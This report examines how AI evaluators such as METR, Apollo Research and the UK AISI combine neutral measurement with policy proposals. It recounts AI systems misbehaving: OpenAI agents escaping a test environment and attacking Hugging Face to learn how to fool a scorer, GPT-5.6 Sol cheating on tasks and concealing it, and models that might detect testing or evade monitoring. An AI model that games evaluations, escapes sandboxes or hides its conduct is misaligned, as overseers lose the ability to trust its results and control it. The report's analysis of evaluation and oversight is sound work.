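# How AI evaluation organizations combine neutral measurement with policy proposals

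## Third-party AI evaluators and the kinds of policy work they do

A third-party AI evaluator is an organization outside an AI developer that tests the developer's systems or reviews its claims about their safety. Most of these organizations date from 2022 or later. They concentrate on frontier systems, the most capable current general-purpose models. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and also test them, but a company with a product to release has a stake in the result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this conflict of interest among the main difficulties in deciding who should design the tests.

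AI evaluators present their findings as impartial measurements that companies, regulators and sceptical journalists can all use. Some also propose what companies and governments should do. The best-known example is METR, which put forward responsible scaling policies in 2023. Under such a policy, a developer states what AI capabilities it can handle safely and what it will do, up to pausing, if a system exceeds them.

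### Three evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents to judge whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and took its current name in December 2023. Donations fund most of its work. It accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses a good deal of free model access from them.

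Apollo Research, based in London, looks for scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues an aim its developers did not intend. In its best-known experiments, from 2024, it gave models a goal, placed them in simulated settings where deceiving the people in charge would serve that goal, and recorded what the models did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff test companies' models before and after release. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* says the aim is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe those models are.

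Some people took METR for an auditor in its early years. After changing its name, METR clarified that it had not "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude. Its work on those models consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations. It was covered by non-disclosure agreements, METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release decision. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, the testers also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems and could take in longer texts. METR added that its first priority was the science of evaluation, meaning methods that a government, a company or another third party could use.

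### What evaluators do

The most familiar job is capability testing, which measures what a system can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it. In some of AISI's tests, the system answers questions and a second model marks the answers against an expert's rubric. In others, the system works as an agent, using tools over many steps, for instance to find a "flag" hidden on a target computer in a capture-the-flag task. In expert red teaming, specialists probe the model's abilities and safeguards. In a human uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with the model's help and how well they do it with existing tools such as internet search. AISI starts with automated tests, which take a few days, and if they turn up something worrying, it moves on to manual work that can last several weeks.

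Showing that a system has an ability is much easier than showing that it lacks one. A low score may only mean that the evaluator chose poor prompts, or gave the model too few tools or no extra training. AISI admits that it is far from being able to claim that its tests reveal the full extent of a model's abilities, and it considers the science too young for a test result to certify that a system is safe.

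Reviewing a developer's risk report is closer to refereeing a scientific paper. In early 2026 Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 and gave METR an unredacted copy. METR (2026) then published a review of the evidence and reasoning, including its disagreements and some advice on lowering the risk. METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. METR also worried that the model could tell when it was being tested, which would weaken Anthropic's assessment of its alignment, and noted some minor misbehaviour that this assessment had missed. Part of METR's confidence came from the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident, rather than from the quality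 of the report.

Evaluators also investigate incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to analyse what the agents had done, and supplied transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. The two groups concluded that the agents had attacked mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas many press accounts had said the agents were looking for the answers. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the two groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The public has only OpenAI's own account of what happened before and after those dates.

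Buck, of Redwood Research, also distinguishes between generating facts and analysing evidence. A capability test generates a new fact, while METR's review of the sabotage report analysed evidence that Anthropic had gathered. He is unsure whether any one organization should do both, because the skills seem so different, and he finds it odd that much of the writing on AI auditing doesn't separate them. The distinction also matters for policy. An evaluator can measure how often a model completes a task without having an opinion about what the developer should do next, but needs some idea of what precautions would suffice in order to judge whether the developer's do.

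### Accuracy, independence, policy neutrality and perceived objectivity

People who praise or doubt an evaluator may be judging any of four qualities. Accuracy is how close its findings are to the truth. Independence is freedom from ties (money, access, personal relations) that could bias its findings. Policy neutrality means taking no side on what companies or governments should do in response to the findings. Perceived objectivity is the extent to which people believe that the evaluator's own preferences did not shape its findings. An evaluator can have any of these qualities while lacking any other.

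An evaluator's accuracy and independence are separate qualities. Anthropic assessed its own model in its sabotage report, and METR still thought the main conclusion was correct. Independence also does not make a measurement exact. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a system can complete at a given success rate. A main author of that research, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence does not fully support. One misreading the author wanted to correct is that the time horizon is how long an AI system can work on its own.

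An evaluator can be financially independent of AI developers without being neutral on policy. METR takes no money from developers, but it is far from neutral. It says it "prototyped" an approach in which developers scale their safeguards to measured capabilities, and it notes that many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea.

An evaluator can also advocate policy and still report accurate measurements. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025), sent to the White House, reported that the time horizon of leading systems had grown more than a hundredfold in five years, to over 30 minutes. It also advised the government to prepare in case it might have to require stronger security for the most capable systems. Whether the figure is correct does not depend on the merits of that advice. An evaluator that gives no policy advice can still get a figure badly wrong by testing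 a model carelessly.

Perceived objectivity is the hardest of the four for an evaluator to control, since it depends on what other people can see. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and used it on most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The conclusions may be accurate, but a reader has to take them largely on trust. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering" for a report whose conclusion relies on facts it does not state, though he means no insult by it and would like a better term. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that METR had "complete independence" to reach its conclusions, but he accepted that the redactions make its work harder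 for others to check. His statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

Independent investigators can also meet with doubt because of how they gained access. After the Hugging Face attack, two commentators, Arnold and Llerena, objected that, as far as anyone knew, the only people to examine the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent. Common Dreams reported their call for a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony. They did not object to METR itself, and named it as the kind of expert that such a body should work with. The investigators' independence is not clear-cut here, because access that depends on a company's permission is itself a tie to that company. But the arrangement could look bad without evidence that OpenAI had influenced the findings.

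Audiences may not see an evaluator's measurements as neutral, even when the evaluator says nothing about policy. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private, bipartisan briefing on AI risk for September 2026, and The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* listed the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra works at METR. Hinton and Tegmark are prominent for their public warnings about AI, and Tegmark's organization ran the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in developing the largest models. A senator could have come away thinking that all three speakers belonged to one campaign, even if Cotra presented only data.

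### Pielke's four roles

The question of how experts should deal with politics is much older than AI. In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, Roger Pielke Jr., then at the University of Colorado, derived four roles for experts by combining the answers to two questions. The first question is about democracy, and according to a review in American Scientist, Pielke names its two possible answers after James Madison and the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider. On the Madisonian view, scientists act like any other advocates and use their knowledge to support an interest group. On Schattschneider's view, they use it to clarify the options for decision-makers. The second question is about science, and asks whether researchers can do their work first and hand over the results afterwards, or whether the people who will use the knowledge should help shape it.

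In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a newsletter series on the book, Pielke describes each role. The pure scientist does not want to engage with policy at all, though Pielke doubts that anyone really works this way, because funders expect relevance. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's questions when scientific methods can address them, as an expert advisory committee does. The issue advocate tries to narrow the available choices, often to a single outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify or expand those choices. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers their options without telling them which to choose.

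Pielke admits that the word "honest" causes some confusion, since he does not mean that people in the other three roles are liars. The honest broker is also involved in politics. *Devaluing Science*, another review, published in The New Atlantis, points out that the broker takes part in the decision as openly as the advocate does but has no stake in the outcome.

Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. He warns against a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who argues for a policy while posing as a pure scientist or a science arbiter. Pielke (2007) wrote in the closing chapter of his book that advocacy often takes this stealthy form, which threatens to overwhelm the other roles, especially that of the honest broker. Stealth advocates use the authority of science to promote a cause. If enough experts do this, each political camp ends up with its own science, and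 people stop treating any of it as common ground.

Most of the time, an AI evaluator looks like a science arbiter. METR says that it publishes research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, which is an arbiter's purpose. An evaluator that proposes a rule acts as an issue advocate, which Pielke considers acceptable if it does so openly. The danger is that readers will mistake a recommendation for a test result. Pielke also thinks it is very hard for any one person to be an arbiter or an honest broker, because everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He would leave both jobs to committees, ideally those of legitimate and authoritative bodies with good connections to policy makers. AI evaluation has developed in a way that doesn't fit this advice well. METR is a nonprofit with a few dozen staff, founded out of worry about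 loss of control. It can be careful and candid, but it is not a committee that represents many views.

### Five degrees of policy work

Pielke's roles sort experts by how they try to affect the range of choice. For evaluators, it also helps to ask how far a particular act goes from measuring towards making rules. This report introduces the ordering below, from the least policy work to the most; neither Pielke nor the evaluators use it.

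1. Publishing findings. The evaluator reports what it measured and leaves it there. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, set out METR's evidence from tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The abilities are growing fast, on their account, and getting harder to measure.

2. Answering an official request for comment. In 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Department of Commerce, proposed reporting requirements for the development of advanced AI models and large computing clusters. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) called the overall proposal valuable, because it would let the government see companies' training plans, their red-team results and their safety and security measures.

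3. Making condition proposals, which concern what evaluation needs, such as access, disclosure or standards. After the Hugging Face attack METR asked AI companies to keep track of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, the investigation of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR has in mind. Investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes.

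4. Making consequence proposals, which concern what should follow from a result, such as a safeguard, a pause or a ban. The responsible scaling policies that appear in METR's *Updates* under September 2023 are the standard example. A government evaluator can do this too: AISI has begun to identify capability thresholds that, in its view, should trigger action to reduce the risk.

5. Campaigning for a bill. Here the example comes from outside the three organizations above. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, builds tests of what AI models know and can do. Its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. The legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. Nothing comparable appears among the post titles in METR's *Updates*, which run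 from June 2023 to November 2026.

The ordering is rough because answering a request is a channel, whereas condition and consequence proposals are kinds of content, so one letter can fit several steps, as METR's 2025 letter to the White House did. METR asked the government to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the writing of formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous capabilities, which is a condition proposal. It also asked the government to prepare and consider requirements for heightened security and other safeguards above some threshold of capability. This is a consequence proposal, though METR hedged it by tying it to whatever "future circumstances may warrant". Testimony can be equally hard to place. In September 2026 METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony that combined an account of the Hugging Face incident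 with advice on how to anticipate others like it.

A reply can still be ranked below an unsolicited proposal, because the government picks the subject and an official who reads METR's letter can compare it with letters from companies and campaigners. Condition proposals come next because they leave open what anyone should do with the results, although an evaluator that asks for wider access has an interest in the outcome, since it would use that access itself. With consequence proposals, the evaluator begins to say what should happen as a result of its own measurements, and campaigning for a bill ties it to a single text that has supporters and opponents.

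Even at the first degree, METR hopes to change what people do, since its stated mission is to publish evidence so that the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes. Wanting to influence policy therefore cannot disqualify an evaluator, or none would qualify. Proposing a policy does not make an evaluator's test results false, but people who dislike the proposal may stop believing the results, and the evaluator may come to need its next result to support the proposal. This leaves open at which of the five degrees, if any, an evaluator loses its claim to objectivity.

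## The judgements inside a measurement

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether any science is free of value judgements. If measurement involved none, an evaluator could protect its objectivity by publishing only its findings. Two METR results, a 2026 capability estimate and a 2025 trial of programmers, show how the question arises in AI evaluation.

### The argument from inductive risk

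Few people deny that values affect which questions researchers study. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought this proved little, since a critic can reply that choosing a question happens before the science starts. He wanted to show that value judgements are part of the scientific method itself. His argument, now known as the argument from inductive risk, has three premises:

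1. Scientists, as part of their job, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.

Scientists therefore make ethical judgements as part of their job. Rudner gave two examples from factory testing. We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

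Let p be the probability that a batch of the drug is safe, A the harm of releasing a poisonous batch, and B the harm of discarding a good one. Releasing the batch has an expected harm of (1 − p) × A, and discarding it has an expected harm of p × B, so releasing is better only if p is greater than A / (A + B). If releasing a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one, p must be more than 99.9%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, p need only be more than 50%. Laboratory tests can help estimate p, but A and B depend on what people care about.

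Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same kind of calculation to attack Rudner's first premise. He agreed that accepting a hypothesis would involve value judgements, and concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Their job is to say how probable each hypothesis is on the current evidence. Suppose that tests on a sample give a certain probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. That probability might be high enough for a vet inoculating a pet monkey but too low for a doctor inoculating a child. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't help, because it is wrong for anyone with less at stake. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each decide whether it is high enough.

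Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that saying the probability is p means accepting a hypothesis about the probability, so the same problem arises again for that hypothesis. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he counted Rudner's point among the most serious difficulties for his own view, and conceded that these difficulties might be fatal to it. He also admitted that real science looks very different from his account of it, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them.

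The dispute matters because "values" here covers more than a concern for public safety. Henschen notes in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk* that the term includes ideologies and material interests, which helps explain why some philosophers felt early on that they had to resist Rudner's conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that Rudner's critics were right about his original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. Third-party evaluators are close to being such advisers, since they test models so that other people can decide what to do.

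Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, objects to Jeffrey's division of labour because scientists make uncertain choices about how to classify what they see long before they have a hypothesis to assess. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers exposed rats to three doses of dioxin, kept a control group, and after two years examined slides of the animals' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the rate of liver cancer. A pathologist has to classify a doubtful slide one way or the other. Wrongly classifying too many slides as healthy will make dioxin look less dangerous and lead to weaker regulation, while wrongly classifying too many as cancerous will lead to unnecessary regulation. Douglas says that an industry-sponsored re-examination in the 1990s did make dioxin look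 less potent and helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

A defender of Jeffrey could ask the pathologists to estimate their uncertainty and carry it through to the final result. Douglas thinks this is often impractical. For example, epidemiologists take causes of death from death certificates, but nobody has a good estimate of how often the certificates are wrong about rare cancers. She also repeats Rudner's point that an estimate of uncertainty is itself uncertain, so someone has to judge whether it is good enough. Her practical objection seems stronger. A rough estimate is often good enough for the decision at hand, and then its own uncertainty does little harm. But an early choice whose effect nobody can estimate may shift the result without anyone noticing.

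Douglas argues that scientists may use their values to help decide how much evidence a claim needs, but not as a substitute for evidence. For example, a scientist shouldn't call a slide healthy because they want dioxin to be harmless.

### Three figures for one model

METR also faced a classification problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release to estimate its 50% time horizon, the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR records how often the model succeeds and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Two parameters together determine how steeply the curve falls and the task length at which it crosses 50%, which is the time horizon.

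Even the human times involve some judgement. METR recruits skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, though the best engineers would be faster. When several people complete the same task, METR combines their times with the geometric mean, and the ordinary average would be about 25% higher. One of the method's main authors thinks these choices were reasonable and that consistency mattered most.

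The choice METR faced with GPT-5.6 Sol made a much bigger difference. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

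| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

All three figures come from the same set of runs. If cheating counts as failure, the model's success rate falls on the tasks where it cheated, and the curve crosses 50% fairly early. If cheating counts as success, the model passes so many of the long tasks that the crossing point is far beyond the longest task in the test, so METR can only extrapolate. If METR leaves out the cheating runs, it has no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The position of the curve is then so uncertain that the top of the confidence interval is almost 900 times the bottom.

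The three rules also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieved by permitted means. This may underrate the model, since it might have been able to solve properly a task it cheated on. Counting cheating as success measures what the model can get the scorer to accept, including on tasks where it never did the work. Leaving out the runs with cheating would be harmless if the model cheated at random, but the missing data came disproportionately from some of the most useful tasks.

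The word "cheating" both describes and condemns. *Making Intelligence* (2022) argues that "intelligence" works similarly in AI benchmarks, which report how systems perform and also set a standard for judging them. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) extends the argument from inductive risk to definitions of artificial general intelligence. It argues that because these definitions could have large social effects, social and political values should influence which ones people accept. METR's definition of cheating leaves less room for opinion, since it refers to what each task allows. But somebody had to write those rules, and METR believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

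If 11.3 hours is much too low, a developer might release the model with too few precautions, and if 270 hours is much too high, the figure could cause needless alarm. According to Transformer, 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. An evaluator that wanted to calm or frighten people could have published whichever figure suited it without saying anything false.

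METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The disagreement is the main point of eWeek's article *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). Publishing all three is close to what Jeffrey recommended. It also partly answers Douglas, because a scientist with several defensible ways to classify the data can report the result under each.

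But METR also concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. In doing so, METR accepted a hypothesis in exactly Rudner's sense. It attached no probability to the conclusion, and didn't say how strong the evidence would have to be or how it had weighed the harm of being wrong. Anyone deciding whether to release the model needs a conclusion like this, but reaching one from three figures between 11 and 270 hours requires further judgement.

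METR had to interpret the misbehaviour too. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported overt cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection. This reasoning is sensible, but an evaluator with less confidence in OpenAI's monitoring could have taken the same behaviour only as a warning.

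OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, though on an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response. It also pointed out that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

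### The headline of the productivity trial

Researchers who agree on every figure can still disagree about which one to put in the headline. METR had to choose in 2025, when a trial produced a result that most people, including many METR staff, would not have expected.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether AI tools were allowed. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with two of Anthropic's Claude models. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the random assignment, AI could not make them seem more productive merely by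 producing more code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Economics experts had predicted that the tasks would take 39% less time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38% less. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other ten. They warned that the result didn't rule out AI being useful in other settings, or later models speeding up the same programmers.

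METR expected people to share the main chart without reading the paper, so its title mattered. In August 2025 notes on scientific communication, METR wrote that it had considered "Developers Overestimate Speedup" as an alternative to "AI Slows Down Developers". The evidence for the first was stronger, because the confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero but was far from the speedup the programmers believed in. METR also thought that the gap between belief and reality would hold in more settings than the slowdown would. And it feared that readers would take a slowdown to mean that AI tools were not capable or useful. It had recently published research showing that AI could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and many of its researchers thought that AI was advancing quickly and that humanity was unprepared.

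This last reason also counted against the milder wording. If METR's researchers were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have obscured evidence that they were wrong. METR rejected the milder wording because it was confident that the slowdown in this group was real, and felt that "overestimate" understated the result, since someone can overestimate a speedup even when AI has helped a little. METR thought clarity was especially important because the result was in some tension with its own earlier work.

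METR also considered putting the paper's neutral title on the chart, but expected that readers given no takeaway would make up their own. Instead it started from "AI Slows Down Developers" and added as much context as it could, including the programmers' experience, the size of the projects and the number of people and tasks in the trial. It was trying to avoid repeating a mistake it had made with its time-horizon paper. Many readers thought that paper was about all tasks, but its claims covered only software tasks that a computer can score, and METR wished it had made this clearer in its blog post.

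The decision is some evidence that METR will publish results that don't suit its outlook. The evidence is limited because the only account of the decision is METR's own. The headline METR chose was also the more eye-catching one, though METR says it generally puts accuracy ahead of influence.

METR's August 2025 research update, *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, reported that AI systems often write code that scores well on automatic tests but isn't ready to use, because of problems with test coverage, formatting and quality. This helps explain how AI could do well on benchmarks while doing little for productivity.

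METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began that same month. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown of up to 9%. The more serious problem was that some programmers now refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. The trial therefore missed many of the cases in which people expected AI to help most. METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change and began redesigning the study.

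Between February and April 2026, METR instead surveyed 349 technical workers. Their median estimates were that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was worded, and three times as fast (METR, 2026). METR doubted that the gains were so large, partly because people in its 2025 trial had overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have put too much weight on it. METR leaned weakly towards the first explanation, which reflects better on its staff.

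The headline METR chose now looks like a finding about early 2025, while the one it rejected describes a problem it still has to allow for. That doesn't make the choice wrong, because METR had measured a slowdown and could not have known then how soon the effect might change.

### The neutrality that remains

Rudner thought that scientists could become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make, since no one can control a judgement they don't notice making. Douglas describes seven kinds of objectivity that do not require science to be value-free, and some of them fit METR's work. Procedural objectivity means that a fixed process gives the same result whoever carries it out. METR's standard rule that cheating counts as failure helps with this because it stops the evaluator from picking a new rule for each model. Detached objectivity means not using values in place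 of evidence, and METR met that standard when it put the slowdown in its headline. A third kind comes from independent methods that reach the same answer. METR does not yet have this for productivity, where its trials and its survey give very different results.

An evaluator can therefore be neutral in the sense that it discloses its choices and publishes results that go against its expectations, even though it can't avoid making judgements. Disclosure has limits, because researchers may not notice every choice they make, and Douglas observes that scientific papers rarely mention the alternatives. Giving outsiders access to the data helps. METR released the data from its second programming trial, and TFD (2026) used it in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to look for differences that an average would hide. TFD estimated a 6% speedup overall, but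 12% on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

These judgements don't commit an evaluator to a policy. To choose a scoring rule, METR needs some view about which mistakes matter, but not about whether OpenAI should release the model. Jeffrey's division of labour is too simple to describe how a measurement is made, but an evaluator can still follow it afterwards by publishing its three figures and leaving the decision to someone else.

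## How METR came to propose responsible scaling policies

In 2023 METR proposed policy as well as publishing measurements. On 26 September, when it was still called ARC Evals, it published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a web page on what AI developers should commit to doing if tests show that their systems have become dangerous.

METR credited Paul Christiano, the founder of its parent organization, with much of the content and design, and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. The Dwarkesh Podcast's notes to *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* described him as leading the push to get AI companies to develop RSPs. Karnofsky worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. In *We're not ready* (2023), he wrote that he had spent much of the past few months helping to spread RSPs, and disclosed that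 he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In 2026, when he was working at Anthropic, he recalled collaborating with METR to "develop and pitch" the basic idea.

Anthropic published its own RSP a week before METR's page appeared, and METR said it had been consulting several parties. People inside and outside the companies were therefore working on the idea at the same time.

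### From a test result to a safeguard

METR thought that a good RSP needed five components:

1. Limits: the observations that would show that going further is, or might well be, unsafe.
2. Protections: the safeguards that the developer needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
3. Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
4. Response: a readiness to pause further gains in capability if a system passes a limit and the developer can't improve its safeguards quickly.
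5. Accountability: ways for outsiders to check that the developer keeps its promises and to criticise the policy, and protection against rushed or secretive changes to it.

METR's main example was biological weapons. A person with enough expertise in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon already, and a future language model might make that expertise widely available by guiding a would-be terrorist through laboratory protocols. A developer could therefore commit to testing its models for this ability. If a model had it, the developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get the model to help with such weapons. It would also have to stop anyone from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, since a thief could run a copy without restrictions.

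METR spelled out what should happen if either safeguard was missing:

| Strong bioweapons ability? | Safeguards against misuse | Security of the weights | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | not yet needed | not yet needed | continues |
| Yes | sufficient | sufficient | may continue to deploy the model |
| Yes | insufficient | sufficient | does not deploy the model, even internally |
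| Yes | sufficient | insufficient | secures the weights as far as possible and develops no more models with this ability until security is good enough |

If both safeguards were insufficient, both restrictions would apply. METR did not want to ban the ability itself, because it would probably come with very useful abilities, such as helping with medical research.

The other example, autonomous replication and adaptation, was closer to METR's own work. It is the ability of an AI agent to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges. METR warned that criminals or hostile states could use such agents as unusually flexible computer worms, and that with even a little human support the agents might become impractical to shut down. A developer that found this ability before its own security was strong enough might have to confine the system to extremely secure settings, pause development,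 or both. For abilities that could cause human extinction, METR suggested that an RSP might commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

METR was already researching whether models could replicate themselves, so in this example it helped develop the test, proposed treating a positive result as a limit, and recommended what the developer should do next. A test can show that a model is able to copy itself to a new computer, but not how much security is enough or that a company should stop work until it has that much. METR called its examples illustrative best guesses and left each developer to set its own limits, but it recommended the overall form of the policy, including the readiness to pause, and published sample language for each component.

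### The claim to broad appeal

METR intended RSPs to appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry about catastrophe. Suppose one person thinks there is a 90% chance that dangerous capabilities will appear in the next few years, and another thinks the chance is 5%. Without settling that disagreement, both can agree today that a developer should stop if it finds such capabilities and lacks adequate safeguards. The first expects this commitment to stop the developer soon, while the second expects it to barely restrict the developer.

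In this sense, an RSP is neutral between forecasts, which is an advantage because it replaces an argument about the future with a test that somebody can run. But METR added the condition that the evaluations have to be accurate enough. Critics on the forum LessWrong pointed out that promising to respond to danger is different from promising to respond to danger that the developer notices. They wanted METR to state clearly that its tests could show a model was dangerous but not that it was safe. People who expect the tests to miss the worst dangers have little reason to find the policy appealing, even if they accept its logic.

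An RSP also can't be neutral about how much risk is acceptable. The calculation for Rudner's drug example applies here. If a catastrophe would be 999 times as bad as a needless pause, the developer should pause whenever the chance that its system is dangerous is above 0.1%. If it would be nine times as bad, the developer should carry on until the chance reaches 10%. Two people who agree that the tests leave a 2% chance of danger could then disagree about whether to pause.

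METR acknowledged this trade-off when it said it wanted evaluations to give reliable early warnings without constant false alarms. But it did not say how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed warning. Christiano thought there was a well over 90% chance that Anthropic's threshold for stricter safeguards was early enough for them to take effect before an irreversible catastrophe. A person could accept that estimate and still want a much earlier threshold.

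The two groups METR hoped to satisfy also left out people concerned about harm from current AI. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic's policy had always focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of current harms, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The same objection applies to METR's template because its limits concern catastrophic risks. A developer could comply fully while selling a product that regularly gives people bad advice.

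METR took no position on when danger would appear, but it did propose what companies should do once it appeared, so its proposal was still a consequence proposal.

### The edit of October 2023

METR revised the page on 26 October 2023, a month after publishing it. Some readers had worried that people would take METR to mean that RSPs were a good substitute for regulation. Others feared that METR would seem to prefer a conditional pause to an immediate one, even if the world could achieve an immediate pause globally and reliably. The revision made METR's claims more modest in several places:

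| Subject | September wording | October wording |
|---|---|---|
| Value of RSPs | "one of the most promising paths forward" for reducing major risks | a significant reduction in risk compared with "business as usual", if many developers adopt good RSPs |
| Voluntary promises | no warning in the opening paragraphs | voluntary commitments will not be enough, and RSPs are not a substitute for regulation |
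| Supporters of a moratorium and people who think it is too early to worry | RSPs are a "pragmatic middle ground" between them | RSPs should have "broad appeal" to both |
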